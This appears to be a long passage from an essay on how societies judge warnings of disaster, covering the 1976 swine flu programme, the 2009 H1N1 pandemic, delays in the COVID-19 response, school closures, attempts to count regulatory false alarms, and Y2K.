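Ten days after the first injections, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their flu shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, and reporters began counting deaths nationwide. Officials then explained that among Americans in their early seventies, 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. They had known this beforehand but had not told the public, for fear of discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

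The programme survived that, but in November a doctor in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in a patient who had just had the vaccine. More reports soon followed, and on 16 December the government suspended vaccination. Investigators eventually found 532 people who had developed the syndrome after a recent swine flu shot. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), the vaccine caused just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases in all. Early estimates put the risk of death at about one in two million.

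Those figures allow a rough check on the decision. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. Suppose the new virus would have been as deadly, and vaccinating everyone would have prevented half of the deaths, or 35,000. Vaccinating 200 million people at a one-in-two-million risk of death would have killed about 100. Counting only deaths, vaccination would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 100 in 35,000, or roughly 0.3 percent. The most relaxed adviser's private guess in March was several times higher than that. By December, after ten months with only one more unexplained case, the chance had probably fallen well below 0.3 percent. So it was sensible to prepare in March and to stop in December, but officials were wrong to promise mass vaccination in March when they could have waited until the autumn to decide.

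This is Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism too. They thought Sencer should have ordered the vaccine at once but made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They also liked that Alexander had in effect asked Sencer what evidence, about what and by when, would make the government change course. Ford had no such criteria in July, when the virus had disappeared but his advisers still said, correctly, that a pandemic was possible.

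The obvious objection to delaying vaccination is that a virus might spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Edwin Kilbourne, the country's best-known flu specialist, wanted people vaccinated immediately for this reason and still defended that position decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. State health officials who had been sceptical told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had come back. Nobody can check that claim now, but even a two-month delay looks tolerable for a virus that might not have existed outside one army camp.

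### Two lessons from one false alarm

On 4 February 1977 Califano's deputy told Sencer that he would be replaced, partly because swine flu had weakened his position. The news leaked three days later, during a meeting about whether to release some leftover vaccine. One of Sencer's staff told Neustadt and Fineberg that trying to vaccinate everyone had been a no-win choice for CDC. If a pandemic came, people who couldn't get shots in time would be angry, and if none came, people would accuse the agency of wasting money and crying wolf.

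Sencer and Millar suffered for the false alarm, but they still concluded that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. They thought $137 million was small compared with the possible cost of a pandemic. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and they list mistakes, such as making the programme a personal initiative of the president, which made it harder to stop. They may have been defending their own record.

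Earlier failures strongly influenced the American response to swine flu in 1976. Officials had got vaccine to people too late in the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, and had held workshops since 1971 on how to do better. Many of them saw 1976 as their first chance to get ahead of a pandemic. Similarly, the analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2002 were partly reacting to the discovery in 1991 that earlier estimates had been too low.

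### The pandemic of 2009

A different strain of swine flu appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Fineberg, by then president of the Institute of Medicine, pointed out in the interview *Swine flu of 1976* (2009) that this strain could clearly spread between people. He also thought policymakers had learned the main lesson of 1976, that they could develop a vaccine before deciding whether to use it or who should get it first.

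Fineberg also warned that when a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, critics of such preparations who say that officials are overreacting will usually turn out to be right. Their position is like that of someone who advises a neighbour not to insure his house this year, which is bad advice even though the neighbour probably won't need the insurance.

On 11 June 2009, when swine flu had reached 74 countries, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Britain's chief medical officer published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 British deaths, and an official review later counted 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and gave about 6 million. By the following spring, laboratories had confirmed around 18,000 deaths worldwide, a small number for a pandemic.

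A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) investigated after a German member proposed an inquiry into "faked pandemics". Its rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, concluded that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people for no good reason. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), Flynn was particularly troubled by "sleeping contracts", which committed governments to buy vaccine as soon as the WHO declared a pandemic. He suspected that drug companies had influenced that declaration, and he complained that the WHO would not name its expert advisers. The Assembly backed him by 60 votes to one, with one abstention (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances*, 2010). In its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE, 2010), it accused the WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger.

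The same month, the medical journal BMJ published an investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). It reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs and vaccines had ties to manufacturers, and that the WHO did not disclose those ties. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, answered in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* that commercial interests had never entered her decisions "for one second". *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions* (CIDRAP News, 2010) reported that she accepted, however, that the agency needed tighter rules for dealing with industry.

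The critics also said that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic just in time to declare one in 2009. Two Canadian doctors, quoted by Inside Story, blamed rigid planning rather than a conspiracy, but agreed that the WHO had dropped the requirement that a pandemic cause severe disease. The WHO maintained that its formal criteria had never included severity, although a description on its website had mentioned enormous numbers of deaths.

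An independent committee chaired by Fineberg reviewed the WHO's performance and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. It criticised the WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, for having no useful measure of severity, and for keeping its advisers' names secret, which fed the suspicion. The committee also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, but few people noticed that conclusion at the time.

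The charge that the WHO exaggerated is weaker than the Assembly made it sound. When Chan declared the pandemic, she said that she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days. Flynn himself described it afterwards as "an influenza of moderate severity". The exaggeration came mostly from the word pandemic, from national worst cases that people read as forecasts, and from contracts that took effect automatically. Those contracts had a trigger of the sort Neustadt and Fineberg wanted, but it depended on how far the virus had spread and took no account of how dangerous it was. (A second outbreak in 1976 would have been a poor guide to danger for the same reason.)

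It is also doubtful that the 2009 pandemic warning was a false alarm. In 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood at CDC estimated that the virus had killed about 280,000 people in its first year, some 15 times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths. The total was no worse than in an ordinary flu season, but more years of life were lost because most of the dead were under 65. The warning was a false alarm if judged by Britain's worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths, but what Chan said on 11 June was about right.

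The Assembly also feared that people would lose confidence in public health institutions, and that this might "prove disastrous" in a worse pandemic, which came ten years later with COVID-19.

### From the first reports to the lockdowns

On 31 December 2019 health authorities in Wuhan, in central China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus responsible on 11 January. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that it was spreading between people, and three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

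The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency, the highest alarm the WHO's rules allow. There were still very few cases outside China. The members also complained that they could only say yes or no, and asked for an intermediate level of alert. On 30 January, with 98 cases in 18 other countries and no deaths outside China, the committee supported declaring an emergency.

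Some governments acted in February 2020, the month that Shumer asks his readers to remember when they think about AI. The United States barred most foreign travellers arriving from China, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty, and for several weeks American doctors could test very few people. Italy stopped flights from China but did not detect an outbreak in Lombardy until 21 February, when it was already large. In Britain, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of that month's emergency meetings, and government activity slowed during the half-term school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

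Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March. The WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The word had no formal force under the WHO's rules, but many governments paid more attention to it than they had to the January declaration. Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reported in May 2021. Its co-chairs were Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The panel thought the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. But the panel blamed governments more, calling February a lost month because most of them waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

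The first report of Britain's official COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its plans assumed that the disease would be flu and that nobody could stop it from spreading. Her second report, in November 2025, described the response of all four British governments as "too little, too late". *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) quotes her conclusion that the governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat or its urgency.

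### What a week cost

The figure of 23,000 made headlines in 2025. Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* describes it as the number of people in England who would not have died in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, if the lockdown had begun a week before 23 March.

The number matches a model that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2021. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave, and 25,600 if the lockdown had begun a week earlier, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. A week matters this much because infections were multiplying. If cases double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples infections by the day lockdown begins. The modelled difference in deaths is less than fourfold, probably because people had already started to keep their distance after 16 March.

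Critics stress that last point. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown began. If he is right, the lockdown had less effect than it does in the model, and an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer people. The estimate of 23,000 also depends on people behaving on 16 March as they did on 23 March, after another week of frightening news from Italy.

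Wood's objection is stronger against the lockdown than against Hallett's complaint about delay. If voluntary caution turned the epidemic around, asking for it sooner would also have saved lives. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Hallett herself found Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether if the government had introduced voluntary measures before 16 March.

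Hallett also had hindsight. In early February, ministers had heard that the virus might stay in China, as SARS had mostly stayed in Asia in 2003. They no longer had that excuse by the end of the month, when Italian hospitals were filling up.

### Did swine flu slow the response?

The best direct evidence comes from Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020. He told a parliamentary committee in May 2021 that in February 2020 Johnson had regarded the virus as a scare story and called it the new swine flu. This is what the cry-wolf effect predicts. But Cummings had left Downing Street after a bitter quarrel and was trying to show that Johnson was unfit for office. Still, his account fits a speech Johnson gave in Greenwich on 3 February 2020, in which he warned that panic about the coronavirus could do needless economic damage.

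Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister who ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine in 2009, was widely mocked for it. The state held about a billion surgical masks around that time. By early 2020 it had fewer than 200 million, and nurses were running out. Bachelot's defenders say that after seeing how the press treated her, her successors were afraid of spending too much on a threat that might not come. That is plausible, but the stock also shrank because old masks failed quality checks and because a 2013 policy made employers responsible for supplying their own staff.

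The French public seems to have drawn a lesson as well. In a regular national health survey, the share of adults opposed to vaccination in general rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to nearly 40 percent in 2010, which supports the Assembly's prediction. Even so, about nine in ten French adults had taken a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, many of them after the government began requiring proof of vaccination or a negative test in cafés.

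There is much less evidence that anyone in power was thinking of 1976. In April 2020, a writer in The Hedgehog Review recalled the swine flu episode as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. So at least one school taught future officials about threats through a famous overreaction. But the case was about how to decide under uncertainty, and a student who remembered it properly in February 2020 would have ordered tests and masks at once and left the rest for later.

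Donald Trump treated the 2009 response as an underreaction. In March 2020 he accused the Obama administration of having let thousands of Americans die of swine flu, and used this to attack Joe Biden. He also doesn't fit the theory because his public reassurances about the new virus did not come from thinking that the threat was small. He told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that it was deadlier than even a bad flu, and in March that he had wanted to play it down to avoid causing a panic.

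This suggests that the 2009 pandemic encouraged Johnson's complacency and perhaps France's neglect of its stocks, but it was hardly the main cause of the delay in either country. British ministers were also following a plan written for flu, relying on data that lagged behind the epidemic, and worrying about the economy. They were late again in the autumn of 2020, even though they had recently seen the harm from underreacting and their scientific advisers wanted a short lockdown in September.

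### Places that remembered SARS or MERS

If memories of a false alarm make people slower to respond to new warnings, memories of a real threat should have the opposite effect. SARS, a coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2003, hit Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, mainland China and Toronto. MERS, a related virus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015.

Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the outbreak was first reported. In late January South Korean officials called test manufacturers to a meeting at a Seoul railway station and promised quick approval, which a law passed after MERS allowed. They approved the first test on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. Both governments in effect did what Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended by preparing before they knew how bad the outbreak would be.

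Official death counts at the end of 2020 appear to strongly support the theory only if a few countries are left out. The figures below are rounded.

| Country | Earlier outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS | 18 |
| Canada | SARS | 410 |
| New Zealand | None of any size | 5 |
| Australia | None of any size | 35 |
| United Kingdom | None of any size | 1,100 |

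New Zealand and Australia did very well without any such memory. Being remote islands that closed their borders helps to explain this. Taiwan is also an island, so this may help to explain its success too. Canada had 44 SARS deaths and a long public inquiry, but its COVID-19 death rate was still more than 20 times South Korea's. China had the most SARS cases of all. Its officials had built a national system for reporting unusual pneumonia, but police in Wuhan still reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

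All these places had also been through the 2009 pandemic. Taiwan and South Korea still did not dismiss the warning about COVID-19, so that experience alone was not enough to make governments ignore warnings. Perhaps a recent disaster offsets the effect of a recent false alarm. It seems at least as likely to me that preparation made the difference. After SARS and MERS, governments passed laws, trained investigators and stocked equipment, so in 2020 they could do things that Britain could not. British officials stopped testing most people with symptoms on 12 March because they did not have enough tests, and greater alarm could not have produced more that week.

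### The schools

Many people now remember the response to COVID-19 mainly as an overreaction, and they usually mention school closures first. Uganda kept its schools fully or partly shut for nearly two years. Some large American school districts took more than a year to bring all their pupils back. In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and two colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a normal school year's learning, and that poorer children had lost more.

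The benefit of closing schools is harder to measure, because governments closed them at the same time as almost everything else. Japan provides one of the cleaner tests, since some towns kept their schools open in the spring of 2020 while similar towns closed them. Researchers who compared these towns found no sign that closing schools had slowed the virus. Few people in Japan were infected at the time, so the result may not hold for London in January 2021.

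The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee go further in their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake*, arguing that plans written before the pandemic had warned that such measures were costly and rested on weak evidence, and that American states with stricter rules did no better before vaccines arrived. The comparison between states is unreliable, because governors tended to impose rules where the virus was worst. The point about the earlier plans is harder to answer, because officials who had called these measures doubtful in 2019 presented them as beyond dispute in 2020.

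Whether the school closures were an overreaction depends on the date. In March 2020 nobody knew how the virus affected children, and children do spread flu, so closing schools for a few weeks was a reasonable precaution. Denmark reopened classes for younger children in mid-April and saw no surge. By that autumn it was clear that children were rarely very ill, and districts that stayed shut had a much weaker case for doing so, though teachers with health problems had reason to be afraid. Hardly any government had said in March what evidence would make it reopen the schools. Alexander had raised the same kind of question in 1976, and both times leaving it unanswered kept a measure going after the reasons for it had weakened.

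The governments' slow initial response also made some of the later harm worse. Hallett found that lockdowns saved lives but, according to North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*, became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. She also said that the lockdowns left lasting scars, above all on children, and that quicker action could have shortened the first one.

A writer could therefore accurately cite her report's findings on February 2020 as evidence of a missed warning and its findings on children as evidence of overreaction. Sweden's official commission, which reported in February 2022, reached a similar pair of verdicts on a very different policy. Its members thought that Sweden had been right to rely mostly on voluntary measures and to keep schools open for younger pupils, but that the government should have taken much firmer action in February and March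 2020.

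## Attempts to count false alarms and missed warnings

A few researchers have tried to count false alarms or missed warnings rather than describe a single case. How to interpret their totals depends on how they selected the cases.

For the first of its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked experts on 14 hazards to find out when somebody first warned of each one and what people did about it. Reports of injuries from radiation began as early as 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898.

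The experts already knew that asbestos and radiation kill people, so they only had to search backwards for someone who had said so. To judge how much trust the British factory inspectors' asbestos warning deserved in 1898, a historian would have to list every other dust and fume that worried them that year and check how many turned out to be dangerous.

The editors also invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for examples themselves. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they examined 88 alleged cases and accepted four as genuine. Two of the researchers wrote about the work again in the agency's second volume in 2013.

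### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a possible hazard before scientists have proved it harmful. Its critics predict that regulators who follow it will repeatedly restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined how often this had happened. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their 88 cases came from just four publications, largely by writers who think governments regulate too much.

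Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a regulator had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. The action could be a ban, a restriction or at least a warning label, but paying for more research didn't count. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it starts at 67 percent.

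To judge the evidence, they read reviews from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and turned to individual journal articles only if neither existed. They usually rejected the claim of a false positive when expert panels disagreed, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement. The totals from their verdicts on the 88 cases are as follows.

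| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

These results are embarrassing for the critics, whose supposed false alarms included radon in houses, lung cancer from secondhand smoke and damage to the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, so anyone who later called the danger imaginary had mistaken an averted threat for a false alarm.

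Nitrites are a smaller example. They keep botulism out of cured meat, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators did not ban nitrites, but in 1978 they made bacon producers use less and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds. Two critics still listed the episode among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

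People can easily credit an alarm with a decision that had other causes, as the history of American nuclear power shows. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed or cancelled about 57 of the 191 reactors they had planned, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Critics still blame public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for ending the construction of new American reactors.

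The four confirmed false positives are all American. The first is the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. The second is southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that destroyed about 15 percent of the country's maize in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize the next year in case the blight returned, which it did, but with much less damage. The third is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that carried a cancer warning from 1977 because it gave rats bladder tumours, by a mechanism that most scientists now think does not operate in people. The fourth is food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation. In 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, regulators withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon, and they approved no new uses until the 1980s.

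Hansen and Tickner don't think these decisions were foolish. Nobody in 1977 could have known that rats would be the exception. Most of the four were false alarms but not clear overreactions.

### Why only four?

Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Under a similar standard, nearly every false alarm about cancer will be counted as unsettled. If half of the 32 unsettled cases are false alarms, the number of false alarms rises from 4 to 20. If all of them are, it rises to 36, which is more than the number of real risks.

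Some of the 32 cases have since become clearer. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Others are out of place among the 32 for a different reason. The human form of mad cow disease has killed about 180 people in Britain, so the risk was real, but some projections had exceeded 100,000 deaths.

Classing risks as either real or unreal doesn't suit such a case, and it doesn't suit acid rain either. An American research programme concluded in 1996 that acid rain had harmed spruce and fir forests at high altitude in the eastern states, while most forests showed no known damage. Hansen and Tickner therefore call the risk real. A critic who said that acid rain posed little threat to forests was wrong about those mountain forests but closer to the truth about the rest of the country. The maize fungus also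 came back but did less harm than people had feared, and Hansen and Tickner counted it as a false positive.

The requirement for regulation excludes another 11 cases, including probably the most damaging health scare of recent decades. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link and no government restricted the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulators, so leaving this case out is consistent, but an estimate of the harm false alarms do should include it. The same 11 cases also include a real danger, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women dangerous infections.

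Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the project was an excellent idea but poorly executed. He objected that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real without showing any actual or potential harm. In some cases, he said, they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements, and in others they had treated a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. He also objected that they had counted the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, were justified. Cox argued that rules like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

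Times Beach, Missouri, which Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk, suggests that he had a point. In 1983 the federal government bought out the whole town of about 2,000 people because of dioxin in its soil. Vernon Houk, the health official who had urged the evacuation, said in 1991 that it now looked unnecessary.

They answered Cox in print the same year. In the 2013 chapter they concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that whether a rule is excessive is a "highly subjective" question. They say they have explained their reasoning so that anyone can repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases they are still confident in the main finding. Part of that finding survives even if Cox is right about a dozen cases. The ozone layer and passive smoking are not among the doubtful ones, so a reader should still be wary of a critic's list of famous scares, though the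 figure of four is much less secure.

### Few compared with what?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". That comparison requires an equally careful count of false negatives, which nobody has made. The first *Late lessons* volume describes 14 missed warnings, but that number only reflects how many chapters the editors commissioned.

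Four out of 88 also doesn't measure the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken, because the 88 are complaints about rules, and nobody knows how many rules there were. The list would leave out any pointless regulation that no author criticized.

Hansen and Tickner also argue that false positives do less lasting harm, because regulators can quickly notice and correct too much regulation. Their own cases are poor evidence for this. The vaccination programme ended within a year, but saccharin kept its warning until 2000. The false alarm over food irradiation may have done the most hidden harm of the four. American officials estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be two to three times its costs, and that treating just a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that cleaner farms and factories could prevent the same illnesses.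 Even if so, the harm would have been hard to notice, because someone who caught food poisoning from chicken in 1975 could not have known that a false alarm might have been partly responsible.

### Thirty-one scares from before 1972

Mazur used a better design in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took his cases from a 1977 book by another researcher, Edward Lawless, on technologies that caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. According to *Resources*' review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings (58 percent) proved valid.

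Lawless chose cases that people had argued about, and for many of them nobody yet knew who was right. Mazur used old controversies so that scientists would have had about 30 years to settle them. Knowledge of outcomes could still have influenced which cases were in the sample. By 1977 it was widely known that thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women, had caused severe birth defects, and a scare that proves justified is easier to remember than one that fades. But Lawless included both kinds, and Mazur had far less freedom than most writers to pick cases that suited him.

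Lawless's sample still can't give a base rate for all warnings, because a warning had to reach the newspapers to become a public controversy. The sample would miss an engineer's memo that a manager threw away, or a scare that lasted a day. It also has only 31 cases. Even if Lawless had drawn them at random from all the controversies of the period, the true share of valid warnings could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent.

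Mazur had both true warnings and false alarms, so he could compare them. Reports of ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as alarms from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news was not already full of health scares. Neither the amount of press coverage nor efforts to hype the story distinguished true warnings from false alarms.

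In Mazur's sample, true and false alarms attracted much the same publicity, so publicity was no guide to whether an alarm was true. This bears on the claim, made in the AI debate, that the way an alarm spreads is a reason to doubt it. His point about crowded news gives that claim slightly more support. But he found these patterns in the same 31 cases he used to illustrate them, and someone would have to test them on new cases before relying on them.

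Rachel Carson would have done badly on his test. She had some scientific training, but she wrote *Silent Spring*, her attack on the pesticide DDT, as a journalist outside any research institution. It came out in 1962, when readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and had just learned about thalidomide. Resources uses her to argue that good odds are not a reliable guide to a single case.

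Hansen and Tickner confirmed 5 percent of their cases as false alarms, while Mazur found 42 percent. The difference is odd because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of only suspected false alarms, which ought to contain a larger share of false ones than Mazur's list of controversies of every kind. Most of the gap probably comes from the tests they applied. Mazur gave a yes or no to every case and didn't require that a case involve regulation.

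The two studies overlap enough to check this. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven. They set aside two, the spray Mace and laundry detergents, because nobody had regulated them, and left the cranberries unsettled. They called two others real risks, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, though American regulators class the flavouring as generally safe. Both studies' totals therefore depend on judgments about evidence, some of which a reasonable person could reverse.

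### Starting from the people who were right

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, and R. P. Eddy, the head of a business intelligence firm, wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help officials recognise modern Cassandras, people who foresee disasters but are not believed. The book includes seven case studies of people whose predictions came true. One is Harry Markopolos, who told American regulators for years that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud.

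Clarke and Eddy found that these people shared several traits: they were proven experts who relied on data and questioned what everyone else assumed, and they felt anxious and personally responsible for getting the message across. Clarke and Eddy then use these traits to assess people giving warnings today. Warwick's review of the book lists warnings about a deadly pandemic, a sudden rise in sea level, a meteor strike and runaway artificial intelligence, among others. The person they assess for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity.

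Clarke and Eddy didn't study anxious experts with data who turned out to be wrong, so they can't say whether the traits are signs of a true warning or just of a determined person. Meredith Whitney, one of their seven examples, was a bank analyst who saw trouble coming at Citigroup in 2007, before the financial crisis. In December 2010 she told a television audience to expect 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and counties within a year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing close to that happened, though she presumably had the same personality as when she was right about Citigroup.

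In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor thinks that Clarke and Eddy are better than most people at choosing which warnings to investigate, but that they never explain how they do it. If so, readers can learn something from their choices but little from their checklist.

Clarke and Eddy's list of current warnings could become a real test of their theory, since they published it before knowing the outcomes. A pandemic arrived less than three years later. This was only a modest success, because many governments already had pandemic plans and expecting another pandemic did not require a theory of Cassandras. The AI warning was the hardest for readers to check. Clarke and Eddy pointed out in a commentary that year that most people who thought about AI had in mind the limited programs in their phones and cars. Readers are most tempted to rely on a checklist of the warner's personal traits when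 they have little other evidence.

### Y2K

Every count needs someone to decide whether each threat was real. For Y2K nobody has managed it in more than 25 years.

Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers were going to treat 2000 as 1900. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the cost of preparing at $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States. After midnight, some credit card companies billed people twice, a spy satellite partly failed and the Hong Kong futures exchange had an outage. But *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found no serious disruption anywhere. The senators judged that the threat had been real and the money necessary, though they were hardly neutral, since they had spent nearly two years urging people to take the problem seriously.

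Sceptics point to the countries that did little. In September 1999 the same senators had named China, Russia and Italy as places to worry about, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. This clear prediction failed. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concludes that most of the worldwide spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The Australian Treasury had been calm beforehand and thought the greatest immediate danger was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers, according to the Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

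The people who had managed the repairs were puzzled too. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports on a conference they held that January. Italy had not appointed a coordinator until late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. When he asked the main utilities about their computers, they told him that everything was already fixed. Multinational companies needed Italian electricity and telephones, so they had been working with the utilities, but apparently no one had told the government.

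Late starters also had an easier job. The hardest part was finding which machines were vulnerable, and the countries that began early published what they found, so the others could go straight to the equipment that needed replacing. Many late starters had fewer computers, and in Russia and Ukraine engineers could run power stations by hand. Some countries turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others may have had failures and not reported them. The senators noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had found many.

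The comparison with Italy therefore shows that one country could wait and get its repairs cheaply. It doesn't show what would have happened if every country had waited, because then there would have been no published findings to copy. In at least one tiny experiment, an American state left three of its computers unrepaired, and they shut down.

But part of the alarm was false. Besides ordinary software, people worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside things like pumps and lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of at least 20,000.

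The public heard little about the improvement. American embassies had been checking foreign utilities, and by November the government had enough good news to decide against evacuating its citizens or sending large stocks of supplies abroad. Journalists who were asked why they had not reported this answered that good news is no news. Readers entered the new year with the old forecast in mind, and many have judged the warnings by it ever since.

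Whether the spending was an overreaction depends on who spent the money. Repairs usually cost a company less than 1 percent of its revenue. If a bank spent half a percent of revenue to prevent a failure that would cost it 10 percent, the repair was worth making if the chance of failure was above 5 percent. A shopkeeper who could have a failed till repaired the same afternoon, for the same price, had no reason to pay early. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that an official American report reached a similar conclusion about small businesses, though it praised the effort as a whole.

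So a researcher compiling a list could enter Y2K as an averted threat because of the bank computers, a false alarm because of the chips, or an overreaction because of the shopkeepers. Splitting it into three entries would be more accurate, but the researcher would then have to decide how finely to split every other case. More research might have helped, but Quiggin says that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed work on how bad the problem was or whether the response was worth its cost, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

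The table sets out how each count, and the comparison between countries, is likely to mislead.

| Study | How cases got in | Result | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Environment Agency, first volume | Hazards already known to be real, with the warnings traced backwards | 14 hazards, all with early warnings | Makes warnings look too reliable |
| Hansen and Tickner | Cases that somebody had called false positives | 4 confirmed, 28 real, 32 unsettled, 24 rejected for other reasons | Undercounts false alarms |
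| Mazur | Public controversies that an earlier researcher had collected | 18 valid, 13 not | Unclear, since it omits warnings that never reached the press |
| Clarke and Eddy | People whose warnings had come true | 7 out of 7 right, by design | Makes people with similar traits look too reliable |
| Y2K comparison between countries | Countries that started late or spent little | Few serious failures | Makes the early repairs look less useful than they were |

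## Experiments and field studies on responses to false alarms

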